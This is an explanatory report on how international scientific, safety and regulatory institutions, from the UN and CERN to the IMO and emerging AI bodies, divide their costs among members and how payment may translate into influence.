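# Who pays for shared international scientific and safety institutions, and what influence payment brings

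## Shared institutions, their sources of money and the meaning of influence

Governments create shared international institutions for work that no country wants to do alone, or whose results other countries would not believe if one country did it alone. Most of these institutions depend on money from their members, who need a rule for dividing the bill. The rule is partly arithmetic, but it also causes quarrels, because countries that pay a large share tend to expect matching influence, and countries that pay little tend to suspect that the large payers already have it.

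Four institutions illustrate the main types. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a joint laboratory on the Franco-Swiss border. Its member states finance particle accelerators that none of them would build alone. ITER is a joint construction project in which China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna is an inspectorate whose staff check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a scientific assessment panel that reviews published research but does none of its own. Volunteer scientists carry out the review, and governments approve the summary.

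An institution's funding problem depends on the work it does. A laboratory needs steady income for decades. ITER's members contribute mostly components built at home rather than cash. The IAEA receives money from the states it inspects. The IPCC can run on very little money as long as scientists volunteer their time.

### Members, governing body and secretariat

All four have a similar basic structure. States become members by accepting a founding agreement. Their delegates meet in a governing body (an assembly, council or board), which adopts the work program and the budget and usually chooses the head of the institution. A permanent staff, the secretariat, carries out the program and drafts most of the proposals that delegates vote on. Drafting these proposals gives secretariat officials some power of their own and a reason to think about who will pay.

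Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* distinguishes how a governing body distributes votes, which can be equal or weighted, from its voting rule, which can require a majority, a supermajority or unanimity. CERN gives each member one vote regardless of what it pays, while other institutions give larger payers more votes.

Some of what people call international institutions lack some of these parts. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, counts treaty secretariats and loose groups such as the G7 alongside formal organizations like the World Health Organization (WHO). A loose group may have no staff and no common budget, in which case its members have no shared bill to divide.

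### Where the money comes from

An assessed contribution is a payment that a member must make, set by a formula the members have agreed on. The resulting table of percentages is called the scale of assessments. In the UN's regular budget, the scale runs from 0.001 percent for 29 small or poor states to 22 percent for the United States, and the IAEA bases its dues on the UN's scale (Baumann and Haug, 2024, *Financing the United Nations*).

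A voluntary contribution is money a member or an outside donor chooses to give. If the donor attaches no purpose, the institution pools the money with its other income and the governing body decides how to spend it. If the donor names a purpose, the contribution is earmarked, and the institution may spend it only on that purpose. The purpose can be as broad as humanitarian relief or as narrow as one project in one district with a partner the donor has picked.

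In-kind contributions are equipment, services or staff provided in place of cash. Examples are ITER's components and secondment, in which a government lends an employee and usually keeps paying the salary. Institutions also earn fees. The International Organization for Standardization took nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on standards sales, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) got 20.9 percent of its 2024 budget from publications, filing fees and similar charges, according to *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024).

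The UN's founders expected assessed contributions, which are compulsory, to be its main source of money, but they no longer are. The UN system, excluding the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, had an income of $74 billion in 2022. Baumann and Haug calculate that assessed contributions made up 18 percent of it. Almost all the rest was voluntary. A study of influence that looked only at compulsory contributions and formal votes would therefore miss most of the money.

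### Four ways in which payment could bring influence

Influence needs a testable definition. A payer has influence through its money if the institution would have acted differently had the payer given less, or given on other terms, with everything else about the payer unchanged. This might happen in four ways, each of which leaves different evidence.

**Votes on the budget.** Some treaties tie votes to payment, so members that pay more have more say over the budget. Where every member has one vote, large payers have no such formal advantage, but they can still gain influence in practice. The UN Charter allows a two-thirds majority of the General Assembly to settle the budget, so in principle a coalition of small payers can commit the large payers' money. In the 1980s the United States pressed for votes weighted by contribution. It did not get them, but the Assembly agreed to decide budgets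 by consensus, and Baumann and Haug cite the judgment that this gave the United States more leverage over spending.

A voting rule shows only that a payer had an opportunity to influence decisions. Evidence of actual influence would be that contested decisions moved toward large payers who began in the minority more often than toward small payers in the same position. How often a payer ends up on the winning side is almost no evidence of influence in a body that works by consensus, because every member is on the winning side nearly every time.

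**Choice of activities.** A payer can also fund an activity directly instead of seeking a vote for it. By the 1980s the richer countries had lost their majority on UN governing bodies. Baumann and Haug describe how these countries moved their money toward earmarked projects that would have been hard to get through an assembly with equal votes. In counter-terrorism, for example, member states could not agree on priorities, so they left the work largely to a trust fund that gets 91 percent of its income from voluntary contributions, and each donor decides which parts of the work to support.

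A donor's influence can be measured by comparing the program that the governing body adopted with what the institution actually spends, before and after the donor's money arrives. An earmarked grant may not increase spending on the activity it is meant for. Suppose an agency planned to spend $10 million of its own on vaccines, and a donor then gives $10 million for vaccines only. If the agency moves its own $10 million to something else, vaccine spending is still $10 million. The grant meets the formal terms of the earmark, but the donor has in effect paid for whatever the agency did with the money it freed. Total spending on the activity is therefore better evidence of influence than the size of the earmarked grant.

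**Staff and leadership posts.** Members may expect jobs for their nationals, especially senior ones, in return for their money. They also intervene in staffing more directly. Baumann and Haug report that states use the UN budget process to decide whether to create or abolish individual mid-level posts.

An obvious test of whether payment brings influence is to compare a country's share of posts with its share of contributions, but the comparison must be corrected for population, the number of qualified applicants and distance from headquarters. In Curl's figures for CERN, for example, Italians made up 16.1 percent of personnel and Germans 9.3 percent. Payment does not explain that difference, because Germany has the larger economy and CERN charges its members by national income. Even a proven link between money and posts would not establish influence, because officials do not necessarily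 follow their own country's instructions. One would also have to show that decisions changed when a post passed to someone of another nationality.

**The threat to stop paying.** This route is the best documented, because a threat usually comes with a date and a demand. In 1974 the US Congress decided on its own that the United States would pay no more than 25 percent of the UN's regular budget. It later wanted 22 percent, which has been the UN's own maximum since 2001. There is a strong case that financial pressure changed the rule, because the demand was specific, the United States could carry out its threat, and the rule then changed to match the demand.

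Silent threats are harder to study. If officials expect a large payer to object to a proposal, they may never put it forward, and there will be no vote or angry letter on record. Evidence would have to come from internal drafts, interviews, or a change in what the secretariat proposes once the payer has left.

Curl reports that some observers think the WHO was slow to declare COVID-19 a global emergency because it feared losing China's voluntary contributions. They may be right. But a health agency facing an outbreak also depends on the affected country for case data and for permission to send in experts, so the WHO would have had reason to be tactful even if China had paid nothing. The delay alone therefore doesn't show whether China's money influenced the WHO.

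The same difficulty affects most claims that a large payer got its way because it paid. When contributions are set according to national income, the biggest contributors are also the countries with the most diplomats, the most laboratories and the most to offer or withhold in other negotiations. When contributions are voluntary, donors can choose institutions that already do what they like. Sometimes the payer wanted what most other members wanted.

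Better evidence comes from cases where payment and national power vary separately. A country's contribution may change while little else about the country does, or a small country may owe a large amount. For example, the International Maritime Organization charges its members mainly by the size of their merchant fleets, so a minor state with a big shipping register can owe more than a major economy. If money by itself buys influence, the effect should be visible there.

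### What such institutions cost

The cost of an institution depends heavily on what it does. Curl reviewed the budgets of 20 international organizations in 2024 and used them to estimate the annual cost of a new AI institution for each of six functions.

| Function | Estimated annual cost | A difficulty that Curl noted |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million | Forecasts of AI capabilities vary widely and rest on judgment |
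| Political coordination | $50–500 million | States resist handing decisions to a central body |
| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million | There are many developers, and the few countries that control the hardware have little reason to share that control |
| Managing systemic risk and crises | $100 million–1 billion | Different sectors need different responses |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion | Private companies can outbid governments for computing power and talent |
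| Sharing benefits | $1–10 billion | Companies guard their models, and some regions lack reliable internet access |

The largest budget in this range is about 300 times the smallest. The IPCC had a budget of about $10 million a year, while the partners in the International Space Station spent about $3 billion a year on it. That is close to the UN's whole regular budget for 2024, which was roughly $3.15 billion, calculated from the $31,509 that each state on the minimum rate had to pay.

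Curl treats these analogies as imperfect. The low figure for a scientific panel depends on unpaid authors, and Curl doubts that volunteers could keep up with a field that changes as fast as AI. Fees would close little of the gap. Curl suggests that charging about 45 companies some $200,000 each for compulsory audits could raise around $10 million a year. That is a fifth of the lowest estimate for a body that enforces standards.

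The estimates matter for influence as well as planning, because an institution's cost affects which funders it depends on. One foundation or middle-sized government could cover the whole budget of an institution that costs $10 million a year, but the work could end if that funder withdrew. An institution that costs several billion a year would need money from the largest economies, or perhaps the largest companies.

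### AI bodies at the end of 2026

Curl complained in 2024 that proposals for an international AI organization usually left out funding. Two years later, there are five initiatives to examine, at very different stages. Only one has a known formula for dividing costs, and that formula exists only in outline.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI resembles the IPCC in purpose. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members for three years, and they serve in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The panel released its preliminary report on July 1, 2026. Member states do not fund it through a scale of assessments. Instead, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to find staff support "within existing resources". When António Guterres presented the candidates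 at a press conference, a reporter asked how a system with no money could do that. Guterres replied that there would be many ways to find funds, according to the UN transcript. Some of the support came in kind, with the UN's digital technology office, the ITU and UNESCO each agreeing to provide staff for the secretariat.

The panel has also named as donors the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic funder. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel did not disclose the amounts, any conditions or the split between cash and help in kind, but they add that this is not evidence of capture. In September the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) went further, alleging in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*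 that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Such ties would show an opportunity for influence. To show influence itself, someone would have to find a passage that was changed because of the money, which is hard for outsiders who do not know the amounts or the conditions.

The network of national AI institutes has a simpler arrangement, in which each government pays for its own institute. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, were due at its first meeting in November 2024, when it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) found that the network initially had no formal procedures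 for admitting members or making decisions. They suggested joint funding to pay for a secretariat and to help poorer members take part. No public formula for such funding is known. National budgets also differed widely. Curl put the British institute's budget at £100 million and the American institute's at $10 million in 2024, so the United States, which has the larger AI industry, was spending much less on testing AI.

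The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) comes closest to a conventional treaty body. China proposed it and will host it in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed the founding agreement on July 16, 2026. Others soon joined, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported 38 founding members in November, when China became the first to ratify the agreement. It needs three ratifications to enter into force.

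Its financial clause is unusually open-ended. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on their classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and that the organization's Council may also consider economic development and capacity to pay. The postal system has ten classes and a separate one for the least developed countries. A member in the top class pays 50 units, and a member in the lowest of the ten pays one. In the UN's regular budget, the largest payer owes 22,000 times as much as the smallest. If the Council applied the postal classes unaltered, a very large economy would therefore pay much less relative to a small one than it does in the UN budget. The Council could widen the gap, and no member's percentage is public yet.

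WAICO may also earn revenue from projects and accept money from corporations and individuals, provided that the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organization's purposes. The Council seeks consensus first and can then decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting, with two-thirds of all members as a quorum. If all 38 founders ratify, 26 make a quorum, and 18 of those 26 could settle a contested scale. If only three have ratified when the Council first meets, two make a quorum and could agree on the financial rules before other members join, so ratifying early could give a member more influence than making a large contribution.

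The other two initiatives are political statements, and neither creates an institution. On September 21 the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched a call for control of the most advanced AI models. It asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counted 22 political leaders behind the call, none from the United States, China, Britain or France. Governments still have to negotiate what the institution would do, and the reported proposal includes no plan to fund it.

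Both governments and companies signed the Paris Declaration of November 9. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists nine national leaders, including those of France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI but not Google or Meta. The signatories agreed to work toward a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to create a public repository of testing tools and results. They also committed to early warning systems for serious incidents. This work needs staff and computers, but the declaration contains no budget, contribution formula or indication of whether the governments or the companies would pay.

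## Dividing costs by ability to pay

Many shared institutions charge their richer members more than their poorer ones, a principle the UN calls "capacity to pay". To apply it, members have to agree how to measure income, how much relief to give poor countries and whether to cap what the richest pay. The UN's decisions on these questions also affect what IAEA members pay, because the IAEA bases its charges on the UN's scale.

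The UN normally sets a new scale of assessments every three years. The Committee on Contributions, a technical body with 18 members, prepares the scale and the General Assembly adopts it. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) gives the Committee's calculation for each country for 2025 to 2027. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) gave the resulting percentages legal force in December 2024.

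### The UN formula step by step

The calculation begins with gross national income (GNI), the total that a country's residents earn in a year at home and abroad. UN statisticians convert it to dollars, normally at the average market exchange rate, and express it as a share of world income. They run the whole calculation twice, once with average income for 2020 to 2022 and once with average income for 2017 to 2022, and average the two results. A short base period better reflects what a country can afford now, while a long one smooths out booms, slumps and currency swings. In 2000 the Assembly compromised by choosing to use both. Because national statistics arrive late, the charges for 2027 use no income data from after 2022.

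Countries below the World Bank's high-income threshold next receive a deduction for foreign debt. The statisticians subtract one-eighth of a country's total external debt from its income for each year, assuming it will repay the debt over eight years. A country with an income of $100 billion and external debt of $40 billion is therefore treated as having an income of $95 billion. The shares must still add up to 100 percent, so those of countries without the deduction rise slightly. This step shifts a total of 0.766 percentage points.

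The reduction for low income per head moves about ten times as much. Its threshold is the average income per head across all member states, which was $11,897 on the three-year base and $11,473 on the six-year base. A country below the threshold gets a discount that grows with the gap:

discount = 80% × (threshold − income per head) ÷ threshold

A country with half the average income per head therefore gets 40 percent off, and one with a tenth of it gets 72 percent off. UN documents call the 80 percent figure the gradient. Members above the threshold cover the shortfall in proportion to their shares, except the United States, an important exception discussed below.

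Three limits complete the formula. Every member pays at least 0.001 percent, and no member pays more than 22 percent. The least developed countries, a UN category with 45 members by the Committee's count, pay at most 0.010 percent each. After applying each limit, the statisticians adjust the shares of members not at a limit so that the total returns to 100 percent.

The table follows four countries through these steps. The figures are percentages, averaged over the two runs.

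| After this step | Australia | Bangladesh | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world income | 1.621 | 0.460 | 18.448 | 24.976 |
| Debt deduction | 1.641 | 0.455 | 18.354 | 25.283 |
| Low-income reduction | 1.940 | 0.169 | 19.319 | 25.283 |
| Floor | 1.940 | 0.168 | 19.316 | 25.283 |
| Ceiling for least developed countries | 1.946 | 0.010 | 19.374 | 25.283 |
| Overall ceiling | 2.040 | 0.010 | 20.004 | 22.000 |

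The debt adjustment makes little difference to Bangladesh's charge. The low-income adjustment then cuts the charge by 63 percent, which under the formula implies an income per head of about $2,500, a little over a fifth of the world average. Bangladesh would still owe 0.168 percent of the total, but the special ceiling for least developed countries reduces this to 0.010 percent. Eight countries benefit from that ceiling, and Bangladesh accounts for nearly three-quarters of the 0.219 percentage points it redistributes. If Bangladesh left the category of least developed countries, its charge would rise about seventeenfold with no change in its income.

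Australia gets no relief and helps pay for other countries' relief, so its charge ends up 26 percent above its share of world income. That charge, 2.040 percent, is the average of two runs that gave different results. In the UN Statistics Division's figures for the six-year base, Australia has 1.609 percent of world income and a charge of 2.088 percent, while Bangladesh has 0.445 percent of world income and a charge of 0.010 percent. Australia's charge on the three-year base must therefore have been about 1.992 percent, even though its share of world income was slightly higher in those years.

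The likely reason is that China helped pay for low-income relief in only one of the two runs. At the low-income step, Australia's percentage rises by 18 percent and China's by only 5. All members that share the cost of relief in a given run get the same proportional increase, so China must have been above the threshold in one run and below it in the other. It was almost certainly below it on the six-year base, which includes its poorer years. On the three-year base, China helped pay for relief instead of receiving it, which left less for Australia to pay.

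The Committee calls this jump a discontinuity. A country that crosses the threshold loses its own discount and starts to pay for other countries' discounts. Before 1979, all members shared the cost of the discounts, including those that received them. That softened the jump, but a country just below the threshold could pay more towards the discounts than it saved from its own.

### Who pays for the ceiling

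The 22 percent ceiling lowers the share of the largest payer, the United States, by 3.118 percentage points on the six-year base and by an average of 3.283 over the two runs. Other members take on these points roughly in proportion to what they already owe, except those at the floor or at the ceiling for least developed countries. China takes on 0.630 points, Japan 0.316 and Germany 0.261, together more than a third of the total. India takes on 0.051. Even Afghanistan's published rate rises at this step, from 0.004 to 0.005 percent.

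The sums are modest. The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3,450,426,300, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. The 3.283 percentage points are worth about $113 million a year, of which Japan's part is about $11 million and India's is under $2 million.

These are the eight largest payers. The last column is the percentage applied to the whole 2026 budget.

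| Member | Share of world income (%) | Charge, 2022–2024 (%) | Charge, 2025–2027 (%) | 2026 charge ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.976 | 22.000 | 22.000 | 759 |
| China | 18.448 | 15.254 | 20.004 | 690 |
| Japan | 5.500 | 8.033 | 6.930 | 239 |
| Germany | 4.521 | 6.111 | 5.692 | 196 |
| United Kingdom | 3.170 | 4.375 | 3.991 | 138 |
| France | 3.064 | 4.318 | 3.858 | 133 |
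| Italy | 2.234 | 3.189 | 2.813 | 97 |
| Canada | 2.021 | 2.628 | 2.543 | 88 |

Actual bills are somewhat lower, because the UN first credits members with certain other income. Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) reports that China paid $641.4 million in September 2026 and India paid $35.18 million in February. Both sums are 7 or 8 percent below a straight percentage of the budget.

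The ceiling saves the United States more than the official 3.283 points. Under the variant of the formula that the Committee used, a member at the ceiling pays none of the cost of low-income relief, so the American figure stays at 25.283 percent through the middle of the calculation. The Committee also published an illustration for the six-year base in which every member above the threshold helps pay for that relief, and each one's percentage rises by 13.6 percent. Without the ceiling, the United States would then owe about 28.5 percent, so by this measure the ceiling saves it around 6.5 points, roughly double the official figure.

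The ceiling also raises what other rich countries pay. Without it, Australia's six-year charge would be about 1.85 percent instead of 2.088. Australia has 1.609 percent of world income, so about half of what it pays above that share relieves poorer countries and the other half relieves the United States.

China may also have benefited from the ceiling, although the United Nations committee says that only one country gained from the 3.283 points. At the last step, China's charge rises by 3.3 percent, while the charges of other large payers rise by 4.8 percent. This gap would be expected if China's charge on the three-year base reached 22 percent while the statisticians were redistributing the American excess, so that they could not raise it further. Its six-year charge would then have been about 18 percent, and the average of the two is the published 20.004 percent.

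### CERN's simpler scale

CERN also charges by income, with far fewer adjustments. It uses net national income at factor cost, which is GNI minus the wear and tear on buildings and equipment, minus indirect taxes such as sales taxes, plus subsidies.

CERN's *2011 Budget* (2010) shows how members' contributions were calculated for that year. CERN took each member's income for 2007, 2008 and 2009, multiplied the three figures by −7/6, 2/6 and 11/6, and added the results. This gives the same figure as fitting a straight line to the three years and extending it to 2011, the year of the bill, which is why the first weight is negative. CERN then converted the figures into Swiss francs at the average exchange rate for July to October 2010 and charged each member its share of the total.

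A forecast of this kind can overestimate a country's income when its economy starts to shrink. Greek income was €163.5 billion in 2007, €170.3 billion in 2008 and €167.2 billion in 2009. The formula gave €172.6 billion, more than in any of the three years, although income had already begun to fall. The UN instead uses averages of past income, which underestimate the current income of a fast-growing country, so it pays too little for a while.

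CERN's 2011 calculation included no relief for debt or low income, and no ceiling or floor changed the result. Poorer members therefore pay more relative to richer ones than they do at the UN. Germany's bill is 64 times Serbia's at CERN in 2026 but 142 times Serbia's at the UN, where Serbia receives the low-income discount. Contributions based purely on income share are probably easier to accept at CERN because its 25 members are closer in wealth than the UN's, and the largest is not far ahead of the next two.

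The 2026 contributions published by CERN include these:

| Member | Share (%) | Swiss francs (million) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.441 | 251.9 |
| United Kingdom | 15.074 | 185.7 |
| France | 12.963 | 159.7 |
| Italy | 9.639 | 118.8 |
| Spain | 7.014 | 86.4 |
| Netherlands | 5.060 | 62.3 |
| Switzerland | 3.775 | 46.5 |
| Poland | 3.311 | 40.8 |
| Estonia | 0.168 | 2.1 |
| All 25 members | 100 | 1,232.1 |

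Ten associate members, including India, Brazil and Türkiye, pay another 44 million francs between them. Croatia and Lithuania each owe exactly one million, which looks like a minimum charge.

CERN recalculates its scale every year, so members' shares change in smaller steps than at the UN. Germany's share in the 2024 scale was 21.13 percent, about 0.7 percentage points higher than now. The UN has considered annual recalculation many times since 1997. Supporters argue that it would help countries hit by war or disaster, whose incomes can collapse within a scale period. Opponents worry about unpredictable bills and about arguing over the scale in the Assembly every year.

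### What the data settle and what members negotiate

The General Assembly requires the Committee to work strictly from "reliable, verifiable and comparable data" and keeps the decision on the scale for itself. In principle this separates the calculation from the political decision, but the calculation also requires judgment.

Exchange rates are one example, because national income in dollars can be badly wrong where an official rate bears little relation to prices. The Committee tests for this by comparing each country's income growth and currency value with world averages. For the current scale, the test identified seven countries, and the Committee replaced the market rates for three of them (Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela). One member disagreed about which substitute to use for Iran.

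The Committee measures income by GNI, though an expert group of governments agreed in 1995 that gross national disposable income was the better measure in theory. Disposable income also counts money such as remittances from relatives abroad. By June 2024 only 65 of the 193 UN members had supplied 2022 figures for it, so the Committee stayed with GNI. It had to use estimates of GNI for 36 members.

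The most openly political dispute in 2024 concerned territory. One Committee member wanted the income of Mayotte, a French department that the Comoros claims, counted as the Comoros's rather than France's, with similar changes for Kosovo, the Golan Heights and other places. The other members refused. The member asked for a vote, but too few members were present to hold one. The sums were presumably small for most of the countries concerned, but reassigning a territory's income would have looked like taking a side on who owns it.

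The parameters that the Assembly chooses affect every country, whereas these disputes about data affect a few. The Statistics Division told the Committee that the base period was the most significant element of the method and that no base period was technically superior to any other. The threshold for low-income relief is equally a matter of choice. Some members complain that a third of the relief goes to upper-middle-income countries. If the UN granted relief only to countries with incomes below $1,053 per head, the World Bank's line for low-income countries, the relief would shift 0.131 points on the six-year base instead of more than 8. Defenders of the present threshold, which is a world average, answer that it is a sound test of relative poverty and that countries already lose the relief as they grow richer.

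Both votes and money seem to have shaped these parameters. The gradient rose from 40 percent in 1948 to 85 percent by 1983, while poorer states became the majority in the Assembly. It has been 80 percent since the 1998–2000 scale. The floor fell from 0.01 to 0.001 percent in 1998. The ceiling for least developed countries, which the UN General Assembly (1992) adopted without a vote in December 1991, has stayed at 0.01 percent. These changes helped the many members with small bills. The overall ceiling also fell over the same half-century, which helped the member with the largest bill.

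At CERN, there is less left to negotiate once the formula is set. The CERN Council approved the 2026 scale by "confirming the correctness of the calculation". It can still depart from the result by a separate decision. The Council waived Ukraine's whole contribution for each year from 2023 to 2025 and, according to a CERN resolution, covered the shortfall by raising the member states' contributions.

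### The ceiling on the largest payer

The United States paid 39.89 percent of the UN's regular budget in 1946. The General Assembly accepted in 1948 that no member should normally pay more than a third, and the American rate fell to 33.33 percent by 1954. In 1957 the Assembly set a goal of reducing the maximum share to 30 percent. It lowered the ceiling to 25 percent for 1974 and 22 percent for 2001.

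The early reductions in the largest contributor's share were easier to arrange than a cut would be now, because payments from new members allowed that share to fall without raising anyone else's. A United Nations text of 1957 proposed using payments from Ghana, Japan, Malaya, Morocco, Sudan and Tunisia, which had joined the UN or were joining it, to reduce the percentages of almost every existing member. It also called for further steps to reduce the largest contributor's share. Nearly every state is now a UN member, so a lower ceiling would mean higher charges for others. Congress helped bring about the cut to 22 percent by tying the payment of American arrears to UN reforms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026).

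In 1950 Lord Wakehurst, the British delegate, gave the main argument for a ceiling on contributions. According to the United Nations record of the debate, he wanted to balance payment according to capacity against the danger that members with very large contributions "might exert undue influence". A second argument is that an institution that gets 40 percent of its income from one government can hardly function if that government stops paying.

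Both arguments have force, but a ceiling of 22 percent achieves only part of what they call for. Without the ceiling, the American share would be about 28.5 percent and the UN would lose more money if the United States withheld its dues, but it already loses a great deal when this happens. In October 2026 India's delegate complained that a single member owed over 90 percent of the $1.46 billion in unpaid regular dues. The ceiling also makes the UN depend more on the next-largest payer, China, and the two countries together are now charged 42 percent of the budget. The ceiling is an awkward safeguard against undue influence, because it was lowered under pressure from the United States, the country it was meant to restrain.

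The argument against this division is that it is unfair. The United States has 25 percent of world income and pays 22 percent of the budget, while Germany has 4.5 percent and pays 5.7 percent. For each dollar of national income, Germany pays about 43 percent more than the United States. No measure of ability to pay could justify that difference, because income per head is higher in the United States than in Germany.

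The cost that a fixed ceiling shifts onto other members also varies. It was 8.467 points in the 2007–2009 scale but only 0.762 in 2016–2018, when the American share of the world economy, measured in dollars, was lower. It has since risen with each new scale and is now high again, although the Assembly has not changed the ceiling.

Some Committee members want a different limit, which would stop any country's charge from exceeding its share of world income by more than a set proportion. If that proportion were 20 percent, Germany would pay at most about 5.43 percent instead of 5.69. Others object that this would take back the relief given to poorer countries, because other countries would have to make up the difference and the ceiling already limits what the United States pays. They asked for a limit that would protect developing countries instead. At its June 2025 session the Committee left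 the method unchanged and agreed to keep studying such limits, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* page. The Assembly has asked for the Committee's recommendations by late 2027, in time for the next scale.

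## Dividing costs by use, benefit or work supplied

A small country with a busy ship register needs a shipping regulator much more than a country with a large economy and few ships does. Some institutions therefore charge each member by its share of the activity they deal with. Others let members pay by doing part of the work, or promise them contracts in return for their money. These methods all change who pays most, and payment in work also changes who controls the project.

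### Merchant fleets

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency that sets safety and pollution rules for ships. When it divides its costs by fleet size, it counts the ships that fly each member's flag, whoever owns them. IMO's *Apportionment of Expenses Among Member States* (1991) contains the formula, which has three parts:

- Members split 2.94 percent of the total equally.
- About 12 percent depends on what members pay at the UN. The formula sorts them into ten bands, with 625 units for any member that pays more than 10 percent of the UN budget and one unit or none for the smallest payers.
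- The remaining 85 percent or so depends on gross tonnage, a measure of the internal volume of ships. Each member pays one share for every 1,000 tons after the first 50,000.

IMO's *Results-Based Budget for the 2024-2025 Biennium* (2024), which still used the 1991 formula, set members' total contributions for 2025 at £37,581,000. For Liberia, the equal part came to about £6,200 and the second part to very little, because Liberia pays the UN's minimum rate. But its register held 272 million of the world's 1,659 million gross tons, or 16.4 percent. Multiplying that by 0.85 gives 13.9 percent of the total. Associate members pay on only half their tonnage, and allowing for one of them, Hong Kong, with 132 million tons, raises Liberia's share to about 14.5 percent, or £5.45 million. Maritimafrica's *Liberia Settles Fully it 2025 IMO Dues* gives the payment as £5.5 million ($7.1 million). Liberia's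 share of the UN's much larger regular budget is about $35,000.

The order of the payers is almost the reverse of the UN's:

| Country | Share of world fleet tonnage, 2025 (%) | Share of UN regular budget, 2025–2027 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 16.4 | 0.001 |
| Panama | 14.6 | about 0.1 |
| Marshall Islands | 11.3 | 0.001 |
| China (without Hong Kong) | 5.4 | 20.004 |
| Japan | 1.9 | 6.930 |
| United States | 0.7 | 22.000 |
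| Germany | 0.5 | 5.692 |

The United States and China each get 625 units in the second part of the formula, and other rich countries together get many more. At current UN rates, the United States can't owe more than about 4 percent of the IMO's total. The IMO therefore depends far less on the United States than the UN does. It relies more on Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which together owe well over a third.

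These three countries own few of the ships. At the start of 2026 they had the largest registers, but the largest fleets by ownership belonged to Greece, China and Japan, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport*. Owners register ships abroad for lower taxes, lighter rules or better service, and they pay the flag state fees. Much of the money Liberia sends to the IMO therefore probably comes from foreign shipowners.

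In a 2024 statement carried by allAfrica, Liberia's foreign ministry cited the country's contribution, about 13 percent of the IMO budget on average, as a sign of its influence there. The ministry has good reason to say this, since the government has to justify such a large bill. Liberia would matter at the IMO even if it paid nothing, because the IMO relies on flag states to enforce its rules, and many of its treaties take effect only after states with a set share of world tonnage have ratified them. Basing contributions on fleet tonnage therefore separates payment from national wealth but still ties it to a state's importance to shipping.

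### Trade, air traffic and chosen classes

The World Trade Organization (WTO) charges each member according to its share of all members' trade. The calculation combines exports and imports of goods, services and intellectual property, using the latest five years of data. A country that exports $350 billion a year and imports $250 billion would have a 1 percent share if the combined figure for all members were $60 trillion. It would owe just under 2 million Swiss francs on a budget of 197.2 million, the total in WTO accounts for the early 2020s. The smallest traders pay a minimum of 0.015 percent, or about 30,000 francs.

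The United States is usually the largest payer at the WTO too, as The Express Tribune's *WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears* notes, but its share is smaller than at the UN. Countries that trade a lot for the size of their economies, such as Singapore and the Netherlands, pay a larger share at the WTO than at the UN.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel, combines income with use. Its long-standing formula gives a weight of 75 percent to ability to pay and 25 percent to air traffic. The traffic measure is the capacity that a country's airlines offer on scheduled flights, and international flights count for more than domestic ones. A country with 2 percent of the total by ability to pay and 6 percent by traffic would owe:

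0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3 percent

So a country with heavy airline traffic and a modest economy pays ICAO more than it would on income alone, but much less than on traffic alone. Minimum and maximum shares also affect what countries pay. ICAO's *Report on Agenda Item 40.3*, on the scale for 2005 to 2007, mentions a minimum of 0.06 percent, 60 times the UN's, and a maximum of 25 percent. Some delegates complained that these limits unfairly burdened countries in the middle. Rich countries other than the United States have the same complaint about the UN's maximum.

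Members of the Universal Postal Union have traditionally chosen their own contribution class, each of which is a set number of units. The least developed countries can pay as little as half a unit. The price of a unit is the amount to be raised divided by the total number of units chosen. If members choose 800 units in all, a country in the top class, at 50 units, pays 50/800 of the total, or 6.25 percent. If it moves down to the 40-unit class, its share falls to 40/790, or 5.06 percent, and every other member's bill rises by about 1.3 percent. The International Telecommunication Union also lets members choose their class.

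Letting members choose their own contribution class spares them the arguments over data that occupy the UN's Committee on Contributions. But a rich country can choose a low class, or threaten to move to one as a bargaining tool. Even in the top class, it need not pay more than a much smaller economy that chose the same class. The system works only as long as the larger members care enough about their reputation or the institution to pay more than they have to.

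### Paying in components at ITER

Europe is responsible for five-elevenths of ITER's construction cost (45.6 percent, by ITER's figures). The other six members, including India and the United States, are each responsible for one-eleventh (9.1 percent). Europe's share is larger because it hosts the project, and France pays a fifth of Europe's share. Once the reactor is running, Europe will pay 34 percent of the cost, Japan and the United States 13 percent each, and the other four members 10 percent each.

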